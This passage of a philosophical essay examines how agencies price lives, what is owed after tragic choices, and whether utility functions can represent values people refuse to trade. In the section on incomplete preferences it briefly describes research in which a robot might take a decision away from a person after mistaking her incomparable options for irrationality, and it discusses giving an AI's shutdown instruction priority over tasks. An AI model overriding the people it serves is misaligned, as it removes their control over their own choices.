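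Changing methods in this way is more than hypocrisy, because each change restores a value that the previous method left out. But hiding a choice also protects bad decisions. A patient can object if she knows that a committee has marked her down for not attending church. If her doctor tells her only that nothing can be done, she may never learn that there was a decision.

### Prices in use in 2026

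Some agencies publish the price they put on a life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it in line with inflation and real incomes.

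In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether medicines are good value for the National Health Service. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, so two years at half that quality also count as one. In 2026, following a government decision, NICE raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result.

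NICE (2026) still tells its committees to consider what else the money could do, because each new treatment displaces spending on other things. The threshold therefore applies the implied-price argument openly. But the new, higher range is meant to support the drug industry and the wider economy as well as health. NICE can also accept a higher price for very rare diseases, between £100,000 and £300,000 per QALY, because medicines for so few patients are hard to develop and test.

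In January 2026, the EPA announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". WGBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the change came with a rule that weakened pollution limits on power-plant turbines.

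The EPA cites uncertainty, rather than the sanctity of life, as its reason for not giving a dollar value. A spokesperson told The Republic that declining to give one does not mean ignoring the effect on health. Viscusi, quoted by Planet Detroit, called it "unprecedented" to give expected lives saved a value of zero. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that regulators have always had to deal with uncertainty and that agencies can do so by publishing a range.

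The spokesperson is right that officials can take deaths seriously without pricing them. But the turbine analysis still gives the cost to industry in dollars, roughly $22.6 million a year according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution’s health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*. Suppose a stricter limit would cost $50 million and prevent five deaths each year. An administrator who rejects it has implied that preventing each death is worth less than $10 million, even if she never states the figure. The EPA has promised to keep quantifying emissions, but readers of its analysis could not work out the price it had set without an estimate of the deaths.

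## What remains owed after a tragic choice

Even an agency that spends its safety budget as well as possible leaves some people unprotected, and it may owe them something. Philosophers usually study what is owed after such choices through cases in which a person must break a serious obligation whatever he does. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, a goddess is holding back the Greek fleet on its way to Troy. A seer tells Agamemnon, the commander, that he must sacrifice his daughter to appease the goddess. His duty as commander to further the expedition conflicts with his duty as a father not to kill his child.

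A moral remainder is what someone still owes or rightly feels after a justified choice has left a moral claim unmet. Martha Nussbaum, replying to readers in The New York Review of Books, assumes that the whole army would have died if Agamemnon had refused to sacrifice his daughter, so that killing her did the least harm. On that assumption, he chose the better option. But if he then told the girl's mother that he had weighed everything and had nothing to be sorry for, he would have badly misunderstood what he had done.

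### Regret, guilt and repair

Ordinary regret is sorrow that something bad has happened, and you can feel it about a fire at a neighbour's house that you had nothing to do with. Guilt includes the belief that you have done something wrong. Bernard Williams thought there was an important feeling between the two, which he called agent-regret. His example is a lorry driver who is driving carefully when he hits and kills a child. Other people can regret the child's death, but only the driver can feel agent-regret about it, because he is the one who killed the child.

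Williams complained that what he called the morality system, which he found in its purest form in Kant, has no room for this feeling. According to Sussman (2014), Williams thought the system allowed people only two responses to the badness of their own acts, full remorse or mere regret. Remorse would be a mistake for the lorry driver, since he did nothing wrong, and mere regret would be no different from what a bystander feels.

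The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a similar accident, in which a boy, Johnny, sleds under a car. The driver, Bill, had the right of way and could not have seen him. Suppose Bill said that Johnny's death was terrible but wasn't his fault, and that he owed the parents no apology. He might be right on every point, yet it is hard to imagine a decent person being so detached.

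A duty to repair is an obligation to explain, apologise, compensate or otherwise act, whatever one feels. It can arise even after a choice that was plainly right. W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down. Sometimes people should do something similar even when they have met every obligation. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda should still encourage Belinda and give her some tips, though Belinda had no claim to the place.

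### The argument against moral dilemmas

In the strict sense, someone faces a moral dilemma if she ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither obligation overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who then goes mad. This is not a strict dilemma, because protecting people from harm is clearly more important than returning the weapon on time. Agamemnon's case is a dilemma only if his duty to the army doesn't override his duty to his daughter.

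William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* contains a harder case. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Ranking her obligations by importance would not help, because the same obligation, to protect her children, requires her to save each of them.

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a good moral theory would rule out dilemmas. One argument for their view, applied to Agamemnon, tries to derive a contradiction from the claim that he faces one:

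1. Agamemnon ought to further the expedition.
2. He ought to refrain from killing his daughter.
3. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
4. So he ought to further the expedition and refrain from killing her.
5. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.
6. He cannot do both.
7. So it is not true that he ought to do both.

The fourth and seventh lines contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false. Opponents of dilemmas say that Agamemnon cannot really have both obligations. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams instead gave up the third line, known as the agglomeration principle. Beirlaen explains in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011) that Williams thought a person who understands such a conflict believes he ought to do each thing, but doesn't believe he ought to do both. What people can do works the same way. A shopper with £100 can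 buy either of two £80 coats, but not both.

Beirlaen agrees with Williams about conflicts but thinks he went too far in dropping the principle. He borrows an example about Smith, whose country's law requires him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, Smith also ought not to fight. He obviously ought to do the alternative service, but standard logics of obligation can reach this conclusion only by combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore suggests combining obligations only when a person can meet them all. This allows the conclusion about Smith without combining Agamemnon's obligations, which he cannot jointly meet.

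This repair blocks the argument above, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another that doesn't use agglomeration. It relies on the principle that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it brings about another, you ought to bring about the other too. At Aulis, Agamemnon can further the expedition only by killing his daughter, so if he ought to further it, he ought to kill her. But he also ought not to kill her, and most logicians hold that the same act can't be both obligatory and forbidden.

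Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the principle about what an act brings about, and there is some reason to doubt it, at least in its broadest form. You ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten, and you can do so only if somebody has beaten him, but it doesn't follow that somebody ought to have beaten him. However, helping the man doesn't cause the beating, whereas the expedition requires Agamemnon to kill. The encyclopedia reasonably concludes that the argument that relies on this principle is harder to escape than the one Williams answered.

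### Rules that could all be obeyed

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that a moral code can produce dilemmas without contradicting itself. She counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Agamemnon, for example, could lead his army and spare his daughter in a world where no goddess interfered. But a rule against all blood sports is inconsistent with a rule requiring someone to hunt foxes, because no one could obey both in any possible world.

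The definition is good, but it offers little help to someone facing a conflict. A defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and must also tell the court if her client lies under oath. She could always do both in a world where clients never lied, but knowing that doesn't help her decide what to do when hers has. Marcus also concluded, more practically, that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer conflicts arise. If lawyers often face this conflict, their profession could change its rules.

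### What guilt can prove

Since logic alone doesn't settle whether moral dilemmas exist, philosophers who think they do often appeal to how people rightly feel afterwards. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who wanted to join the Free French forces and avenge his brother, but whose mother depended on him for consolation. He will feel guilty about his mother if he leaves and about failing to fight if he stays. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) summarises the argument philosophers draw from such cases. Guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted otherwise. In some hard choices, guilt is appropriate whichever option the person takes, so the person does wrong either way.

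McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replies that the student may be feeling regret, which is appropriate whenever something good has been lost, even unavoidably. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain, but she won't think she did wrong. Regret can be as intense as guilt, so the strength of the student's feeling doesn't show which of the two it is. And insisting that he should feel guilt assumes that he has done wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove.

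McConnell is right that the inference is circular, but his description of the feeling is incomplete. He says that people cannot regret having done the most rational thing, though they can regret living in a world where such choices arise. Agamemnon surely regrets the killing itself, as his own act. Agent-regret fits him better than guilt or sorrow about the state of the world. It doesn't imply that he did wrong, because the blameless lorry driver feels it too.

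Guilt may be poor evidence of wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many moral psychologists think people reach moral judgements both by quick emotional reactions and by slower reasoning. If the quick reactions evolved because they discourage antisocial behaviour, people will tend to feel guilty whenever they break an important moral rule, even if they were right to break it. This would explain why guilt is so common after hard choices, though it wouldn't show that the guilt is never deserved.

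Philosophers who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist usually say that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and that she does nothing wrong if she saves either. Similarly, if two strangers are drowning and you can reach only one, few people would say that you do wrong no matter which one you save. Greenspan (1983) also doubts that a doctor with two equally needy patients, Marcus's own example, should feel guilty whichever one he treats. This answer is harder to accept in Sophie's case, because she has to hand a child over to be killed, whereas the rescuer only fails to reach someone in time.

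Fives (2024) argues that Williams also needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on an overridden reason. Some reasons disappear. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch and she releases you from the promise, you have nothing to regret when you stay at home. But if you miss lunch because you stopped to help the victim of an accident, she has been left waiting at the restaurant, and you should at least explain. The difference seems to be whether the other person still has a claim that you have not met. If so, remainders don't depend on whether there are dilemmas in the strict sense, because your duty to help the victim clearly overrode your promise.

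### Requirements nobody could meet

The philosopher Lisa Tessman goes further, arguing that people sometimes do wrong even when they could not have avoided it. Her book *Moral Failure* (2015) is mostly about conflicts between moral requirements, as she explains in *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (Blog of the APA, 2017). She calls a requirement negotiable if some other good can make up for failing to meet it, and non-negotiable if nothing can. You can make up for a missed lunch by arranging another, but if parents can afford treatment for only one of their two chronically ill children, nothing they do for the sicker child makes up for leaving the other in pain.

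Tessman's *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives this example and another of a woman who escapes persecution with her children but has to abandon her elderly parents. In her view, moral requirements come from what people love and value, and nobody designed human life so that we would care only about things we can protect. When a loss is serious and irreparable, the requirement to prevent it stays in force even if nobody could have met it. Tessman therefore rejects the principle that ought implies can, which Williams kept.

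Tessman also thinks friends and therapists are wrong to comfort such people by telling them that it wasn't their fault and they should let it go. The woman's anguish expresses how much her parents matter to her, as grief expresses love for someone who has died. But she may make the opposite mistake and condemn herself as if she had freely chosen to betray them. Tessman would tell her that she is responsible for a wrong, but that her dignity is intact and she has kept her integrity because the wrong was unavoidable.

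This advice is humane, and much of it holds even if Tessman is wrong about the principle. McConnell could agree that the woman's anguish is valuable and call it regret. He could also object that feeling bound to do something doesn't prove that one is. Tessman can reply that people construct morality out of what they experience as required, but few of her opponents will accept that view.

Part of the disagreement may be about what moral theory is for. According to a review of *Moral Failure*, Tessman wants philosophers to focus less on guiding action and more on representing moral experience accurately. If "ought" is meant to guide a choice, telling the woman that she ought to take everyone with her is pointless. But the word can also describe what her parents could rightly expect from a daughter, which may be more than she can do.

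Another of Tessman's examples is harder to accept. An aid worker gives out all his food, water and medicine and then has to turn away dozens of people who are still waiting. If he has done wrong, then almost everyone with limited time and money does wrong nearly all the time. If unavoidable wrongdoing were that common, it would be hard to treat it as the grave matter it is for the woman who left her parents. It is more plausible that the people in the queue have a claim on the world's governments, which could have sent more food, than that the aid worker has wronged them.

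### The tragic question

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions that a choice may raise. The obvious question is what to do. The tragic question is whether any of the options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She thinks cost–benefit analysis helps with only the obvious question, and often hides a tragic situation by implying that no other question matters.

The two questions have independent answers. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) uses the example of Eteocles, another of Aeschylus's heroes, who chose to kill his own brother rather than let their whole city be destroyed. He could easily rank the options, because losing the city was clearly worse, but killing his brother was still a horrible wrong. She is correcting Amartya Sen, who argues that the options in a tragic choice cannot be ranked. A choice can therefore be tragic even when its options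 are comparable. Options can also be impossible to rank without the choice being tragic. A graduate who can't rank law against music, for example, wrongs nobody by choosing either.

For Nussbaum, an option involves serious wrong if it denies someone a basic entitlement, such as adequate health or education. Money or a larger share of some other good doesn't make up for this. A citizen whose government violates her religious freedom has a complaint even if she is well fed and secure. The unmet entitlement is a special kind of loss, not just a large one, and nobody would have to bear it in a fully just society.

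Nussbaum's main example of what the tragic question changes is schooling in India. Some poor parents keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. An economist would naturally ask how much schooling to trade for how much income. Nussbaum thinks children are entitled to both, so a government should also ask how to spare families the choice. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal worth more than the lost wages. She reports that the programme almost wiped out illiteracy there, and that India's Supreme Court later made the meal mandatory in all government schools.

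If someone had thought to include the meals among the options, a good cost–benefit analysis would have favoured them too, as an economist could object. But an analyst who compares only school without wages and wages without school has no particular reason to look for a third option unless she asks whether both wrong somebody. It is less clear how often asking this question leads officials to new options, because the example shows only that a remedy existed.

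In her reply in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum credits Hegel's remarks on Greek tragedy for the idea of looking ahead. Sophocles' Antigone had to choose between her religious duty to bury her brother and her own life. Modern liberal states have largely removed that choice by passing laws that protect religious practice. Nussbaum applies the same reasoning to animal experiments, which she thinks bring great benefits but wrong the animals. She wants scientists to move as fast as possible to computer simulations and other methods that harm no sentient creature. She does not consider it tragic to kill tsetse flies to protect other animals, because she believes insects are not sentient and so cannot be wronged.

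Preventing tragic choices costs money, however, and governments have to decide which ones to prevent. By paying for dialysis, Congress prevented tragic choices for kidney patients but not for people with other fatal diseases. The number of tragic choices also depends on the minimum a society thinks people are entitled to. Nussbaum acknowledges that if a society sets this minimum too high, it will face tragic conflicts everywhere that no ingenuity can resolve, and if it sets the minimum too low, it will overlook real wrongs.

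### A ranking and a record

Suppose a hospital director has one liver for two dying children and decides by ranking the options. He assigns 10 to saving Johnny and 8 to saving the other child, so he saves Johnny. A tourist might assign the same numbers to a week at the beach and a week in the mountains. The ranking doesn't distinguish a choice between two pleasures from a choice in which a child dies either way.

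Negative numbers wouldn't help. Subtracting 20 from every number in a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged, so values of −10 and −12 describe the same ranking as 10 and 8. The director could decide that zero means nobody has an unmet claim, but that would add information the ranking doesn't contain. Even then, a single total could hide an unmet claim, since an option that denies a child treatment would score above zero if it benefited other people enough.

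*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes a type of moral theory that requires people to compare all the moral reasons for each option, as the director does. Such a theory leaves no room for dilemmas. Adding absolute prohibitions can make room for them, because two prohibitions may together rule out every option. But this would not help the director choose, and it would not account for smaller remainders, such as what you owe a friend after missing a lunch together.

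The omission affects what the director does next. Suppose he has a free hour and could use it to explain his decision to the other child's parents. If he only ranks outcomes, he will spend the hour on another patient whenever that would do slightly more good. If he thinks he owes the parents an explanation, he has a reason to give the hour to them in particular. Or suppose another liver arrives a week later, and the child he passed over is now competing with a new patient who is equally sick. Many people would think the first child has the stronger claim, but a director who looks only at the patients' present condition would have no reason to prefer either one.

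The director could keep the ranking and add a record of unmet claims. Each entry would name the claimant and list what they were due, why the hospital failed to provide it, and what the hospital could still do for them. The entry for the second child might include an explanation to the parents, the best available care, and priority for the next suitable liver. Thirty such entries in a year would also give the hospital a reason to recruit more donors, much as Nussbaum's question gave Kerala a reason to serve school lunches.

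The director would still need a record of the claims if he ranked whole courses of action instead of single decisions, as a defender of ranking might propose. Ranking saving Johnny and then talking to the other parents above saving Johnny and saying nothing would produce the right behaviour, but the director would have to know already that he owed the parents a conversation to build it into the ranking.

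The director would need an account of which claims survive when they lose, because a record of every disappointed wish would put Belinda's place on the team beside a child's death. He would also have to decide what closes an entry. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, interviewed for Philosophy Talk's *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity* (2005), holds that someone who faces a dilemma must compensate people or limit the damage. But if a payment closed every entry, the record would become a list of prices, and a hospital could neglect anyone it could afford to compensate. The parents in Haifa who came late once there was a fine seem to have reasoned this way. Nussbaum says that even reparations cannot completely remove Agamemnon's guilt, and Tessman that nothing can make up for breaking a non-negotiable requirement. To respect these views, the director would have to leave some entries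 open permanently and avoid treating his ability to compensate people as a reason to wrong them.

The record could therefore supply most of what a bare ranking leaves out about how to act, but it could not make a director feel regret. A director who feels none can still help the parents by explaining his decision, paying for their travel and putting their child first in line, though it would be untrue for him to say he is sorry.

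## Whether one scale can represent values people will not trade

The hospital director assigned 10 to saving Johnny and 8 to saving the other child, and these numbers form a small utility function. Whether such a function could also represent someone who would never sell a friend depends on where the numbers come from.

If a person can rank a finite number of options from worst to best, we can assign them numbers that show their order, but not how much better one option is than another. Decision theorists use lotteries to measure that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she would be equally happy with Bangkok or a ticket that has a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff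 a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. This is the ticket's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent a person as maximising expected utility if, and only if, her preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
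- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when both come with the same chance of some third thing.

The theorem is proven, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a proof that the computer program Lean 4 has checked. The disputes are about whether reasonable people have to satisfy the axioms.

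Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* explains that rational people only act as if they maximise expected utility, and need not have the concept. The theorem therefore does not show that people pursue utility. Someone who nurses her mother out of love may satisfy all four axioms, and her mother's survival then gets a high number because she would give up a great deal for it. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* calls this number "decision utility" because it describes what a person would choose, not her welfare.

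### What a finite weight permits

Suppose a system gives one point to every dollar and five million points to your friendship with Eve. It will refuse a billionaire's offer of $1 million to end the friendship, but will accept $5,000,001. Raising the friendship to five billion points only raises the price to $5,000,000,001. Similarly, if a system applied the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value of a statistical life to a particular person, which the figure is not meant for, it would let someone kill her for $14,200,001.

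Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, but this may only raise the price. Suppose every tenfold increase in your wealth is worth ten points, you have $100,000, and the friendship is worth forty points. The system will sell the friendship for any offer that brings your wealth above a billion dollars.

There is an exception if the value of money levels off. Suppose the first extra million dollars is worth 50 points, further millions are worth less and less, and no sum is worth more than 100. (The formula 100*m*/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of millions, behaves like this.) If the friendship is worth 150 points, the system will not sell it for any guaranteed sum. An ordinary utility function can therefore represent a friendship that is emphatically better than money. The leveling off also makes the change from a distant friendship to a close one less abrupt. A friendship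 worth 99 points sells for $99 million, one worth 99.9 points sells for $999 million, and one worth 100 points has no price.

However, the billionaire can still buy a chance of ending the friendship. If he offers a million dollars for a draw with a one-in-four chance of losing Eve, the system accepts, because the gain of 50 points exceeds the expected loss of 37.5. Any function that satisfies continuity will rank some risk of this kind as worth taking. Taking such a risk seems right when driving to a restaurant, but many people would find the billionaire's draw as insulting as his original offer.

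Levelling off also protects less when an official adds up points for many people. Ten dollars is worth about a thousandth of a point to one person on the same scale, so giving ten dollars each to slightly more than 150,000 people would outweigh the loss of one close friendship.

### Putting one good first

Lexical priority is the most direct way to rule out trading one value for another. If safety has lexical priority over money, a person always prefers the safer option and considers money only when two options are equally safe. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no real-valued utility function can represent such a ranking when both goods vary continuously.

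Suppose there were such a function. At each level of safety, it must assign a higher number to having a dollar than to having nothing, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gap for a higher level of safety must lie entirely above the gap for a lower one, because the safer option is better even without the dollar, so the gaps never overlap. Every gap, however narrow, contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every point on a continuous line. Since the levels of safety form a continuous line, there are more of them than there are fractions, and the function cannot exist.

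The proof does not apply if the first good comes in whole units. A hospital could score an outcome by adding the number of lives saved to a figure for money that never reaches 1. Two lives and no money would then always beat one life and any amount of money. But the score would no longer always put lives first once the hospital faced risks, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving another life adds only 0.001 to the expected score, and money could add more.

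Keeping the priority under risk requires giving up continuity. Each option then gets two numbers instead of one, and the second matters only if the first numbers are equal. But someone who puts her own survival first in this way will not cross a road for a dollar, or even a million dollars, because crossing carries some risk of death. Since two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, money would hardly ever affect her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people say they would not accept any chance of death for ten dollars, yet would presumably cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

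Lexical priority works better for a rule about what to do than for an outcome such as survival. You can be sure of keeping a rule against selling friends, because you normally know whether you are selling one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies lexical priority to the rule that an AI system should shut down when a person tells it to. If obeying has only a finite weight, a valuable enough task can outweigh it, so the paper gives the instruction priority over every task.

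This is a sensible use of the idea, since the system can usually detect whether someone has told it to shut down. But the problem of the road returns if there is even a slight chance that the system has missed an instruction. If that chance is one in a billion and checking again would lower it, a strict priority would require the system to keep checking instead of working.

### Infinite value

We might instead give a life infinite utility. No sum of money could then match it, but we also could not distinguish between different chances of saving it. Suppose one treatment has a 90 per cent chance of saving a patient and another has a 1 per cent chance. Ninety per cent of infinity and one per cent of infinity are both infinite, so the two treatments have the same expected utility, and a doctor who maximised expected utility could choose either.

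Infinite values cause a worse problem when an option might either save a life or end one. A risky operation has some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Telling the doctor to compare probabilities whenever a life is at stake, and to consider money only if they are equal, is lexical priority again. It would stop her from crossing the road to the hospital, because crossing carries a small risk of death.

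Using an enormous finite number avoids the undefined sums but lets tiny probabilities dominate decisions. If a life is worth a trillion dollars, removing a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth $1,000. A family that reasoned this way would soon spend all its money on remote dangers. People who say a value is absolute do not usually behave this way. Baron and Leshner found that many of them accept a small enough chance of violating it.

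### Drawing a line

A threshold limits the priority instead of making it absolute. The philosopher James Griffin suggested that enough of one good may outrank any amount of another, though a smaller amount does not. In Chang's example, perhaps no amount of chocolate could make up for losing the use of a large toe, but enough chocolate could make up for a more trivial loss of the use of one's limbs. Moderate versions of deontology use a threshold in the opposite direction. They forbid lying or killing even when it would do more good, but allow it when the stakes are high enough, for example to prevent a nuclear holocaust.

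Thresholds fit what many people say about hard cases, but they produce odd results at the margin. Suppose a hospital may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor unless doing so would save at least a thousand people. Taking it to save 999 is forbidden, but adding one more patient makes it permissible, even though saving that patient alone would not come close to justifying it. The same problem arises wherever the threshold is set. A threshold with no exact position is more believable, but a system that has to act needs some rule for the doubtful cases.

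A different kind of threshold applies to probabilities. Someone could give life lexical priority but ignore any risk of death below one in a million, which would let her cross the road. But if she takes 10,000 separate risks of one in two million, she ignores every one of them, though together they give her about a one-in-200 chance of dying. She would refuse the same risks if she considered them as a single plan. Her decision therefore depends on how she groups the risks, and a company that wanted to expose people to a danger could divide it into risks small enough to ignore.

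### Leaving some options unranked

The repairs so far assume that any two options can be ranked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption is often false. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. You may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, which they call a preferential gap. Utility functions cannot represent such gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

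We could use several utility functions instead of one, and say that a person prefers an option only if all of them rank it higher. For example, the functions might assign your friendship with Eve values ranging from $200,000 to $5 million. You would then prefer the friendship to a dollar, have no preference between it and a million dollars, and prefer $6 million to the friendship. This represents some uncertainty about the exchange rate, but it still implies that you would trade the friendship for enough money.

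A system could avoid fixing a range by ranking one option above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes this approach as the standard technical response to Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The system keeps a list of the options that no other option beats. This rule is too weak, because the list would include both keeping Eve, a close friend, and taking a dollar. The first is better for friendship and the second is better for money, so the system could not rank the friend above the dollar.

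Incomplete preferences also do not rule out selling a friendship. If Eve's friendship and a million dollars are incomparable, neither is worse than the other, so by Sen's standard you may choose either. Incompleteness can keep a system from requiring you to sell, but the system needs a further rule to ensure that it never sells on your behalf.

### The money pump and how to avoid it

Many decision theorists have worried that people with incomplete preferences could lose money through a series of permissible choices. Suppose a graduate has an offer from a law firm at $100,000 a year and cannot rank law against music. She may swap the offer for a place in an orchestra, and may later swap that for a law job identical to the first except that it pays $90,000, because she can't rank that job against music either. She ends up with a plainly worse job than she started with. Johan Gustafsson uses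 this kind of argument, called a money pump, to defend completeness, and then relies on completeness to defend the other axioms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the graduate can protect herself by refusing any option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the law job at $100,000, she will not take the same job at $90,000. Sami Petersen has turned this idea into a general rule and argues that people who follow it cannot be exploited in this way.

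The policy makes past choices matter, which some decision theorists reject because, on the usual view, only what lies ahead should affect a decision. If two musicians in the same orchestra have identical preferences and both receive the $90,000 offer, one may accept it but the other may not, because she once turned down $100,000. But the second musician has a good reason to remember her earlier refusal, since forgetting it would let somebody lead her to accept less than she had already turned down.

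A more practical difficulty is that people change their minds. Suppose the second musician has come to hate the orchestra. Taken literally, the policy would keep her there because the law job used to pay more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Broome's view that there is a puzzle only if she has not repudiated her earlier choice. If she now thinks music was a mistake, it makes sense for her to take the law job at the lower salary. The policy therefore needs an exception for real changes of mind, and a system that follows it must distinguish them from ordinary wavering.

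The money pump does not give people a strong reason to invent preferences they lack, and inventing them can do harm. Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that learns what a person wants from her choices, then either acts or leaves the decision to her. If she has to choose between options she can't compare, she may pick law on Monday and music on Tuesday. They prove that she will then look less than fully rational to the robot. Earlier work showed that a robot has less reason to defer to someone when it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational. The robot could therefore take a decision away from her because it mistook her inability to compare the options for an error.

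Training an AI chatbot usually involves forced choices. People pick the better of two answers, and a second system, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. A person who finds the answers incomparable still has to pick one.

### Counting the exchange itself

Raz describes a ranking that accounts for people's refusals without incomparability. Avoiding a direct exchange of friendship for money ranks first, having the friendship second, and having the money third. This ranking treats the exchange as part of the outcome, so keeping Eve after refusing the billionaire and losing her by moving away for a job differ in more than who has the friendship or the money.

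Suppose avoiding a direct exchange is worth 100 points, having a friend is worth 10, and a million dollars is worth 1. A new job in another city is worth 15, because it brings interesting work as well as pay.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The billionaire offers a million dollars for Eve | Refuse: 100 + 10 = 110 | Accept: 1 | Refuse |
| Someone offers to sell you a friend for a million dollars | Refuse: 100 + 1 = 101 | Accept: 10 | Refuse |
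| A job would end your closeness with Eve | Stay: 100 + 10 = 110 | Move: 100 + 15 = 115 | Move |

A single utility function now rules out buying or selling friends but permits the job, which is the pattern Raz wanted to explain. But if every further million is worth another point, selling Eve still ranks higher than keeping her at any price over $110 million. To prevent this, we would have to let the value of money level off or give avoiding the exchange lexical priority. The ranking also implies that a lonely person should refuse the bargain in which God takes her yacht and gives her a friend, but Chang thinks, plausibly, that she should accept.

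Decision theorists often defend expected utility by redescribing outcomes in this way. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Removing a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so these preferences violate independence. Broome suggests that winning nothing may be worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain, perhaps because of regret. If we count this as a different outcome from winning nothing in the second pair, the preferences no longer violate independence.

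Redescription risks excusing any set of preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. She could claim that tea when she might have had coffee is a different outcome from tea when she might have had juice. If we always accept such claims, no set of preferences could violate the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the theory would then be "effectively vacuous or impotent" as a standard of rationality. Some philosophers respond by limiting the differences between outcomes that a person may reasonably care about. Others accept the result and treat the theory as a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires.

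We have some independent reason to believe Raz's ranking. People object to selling a friend and to selling time with a spouse for similar reasons, and the ranking predicts that they will mind giving up that time for cash more than for a distant job. Someone who minded both equally, or who sold one close friend but refused on principle to sell another, would not fit the ranking. In the tea case, however, the only reason to believe in the difference is that it rescues the theory.

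The description of the outcome may still need further changes. If avoiding exchanges is simply a good result, you should sell one friend today to stop yourself selling two next year. Most people who refuse to sell friends would not accept this. The theory allows outcomes to include who did something and when, so we could specify that what matters is whether you make an exchange now. But each such addition makes the conclusion depend more on how we describe outcomes and less on the rule about maximising. The function can represent the refusal, but we included the exchange in the outcome because of Raz's account of friendship.

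### Three ways to misrepresent a value

A system misrepresents someone's choices if it picks an option she would reject, as when it sells Eve for $5,000,001. It misrepresents the structure of her values if it gets the relations between them wrong, for instance by ranking law above music when she has no preference. It misrepresents her attitude if it treats a friend as something to weigh against money, even if it never chooses the money. The repairs help with these problems to different degrees.

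| Repair | Choices it corrects | Choices it still gets wrong | Effect on structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money's value levels off | Selling a close friend for a certain sum | Sells a chance of losing the friend | Some friendships outrank any sum, but no gaps |
| Lexical priority | Selling at any price | Refuses to cross a road | The first good always outranks the second, and no gaps |
| Infinite value | Selling at any price | Treats a 1 per cent chance of rescue like a 90 per cent chance | Loses differences between risks to life |
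| Thresholds | Selling above the line, or obeying a rule in a catastrophe | Changes abruptly at the line, or ignores risks that add up | Priority only within limits, and no gaps |
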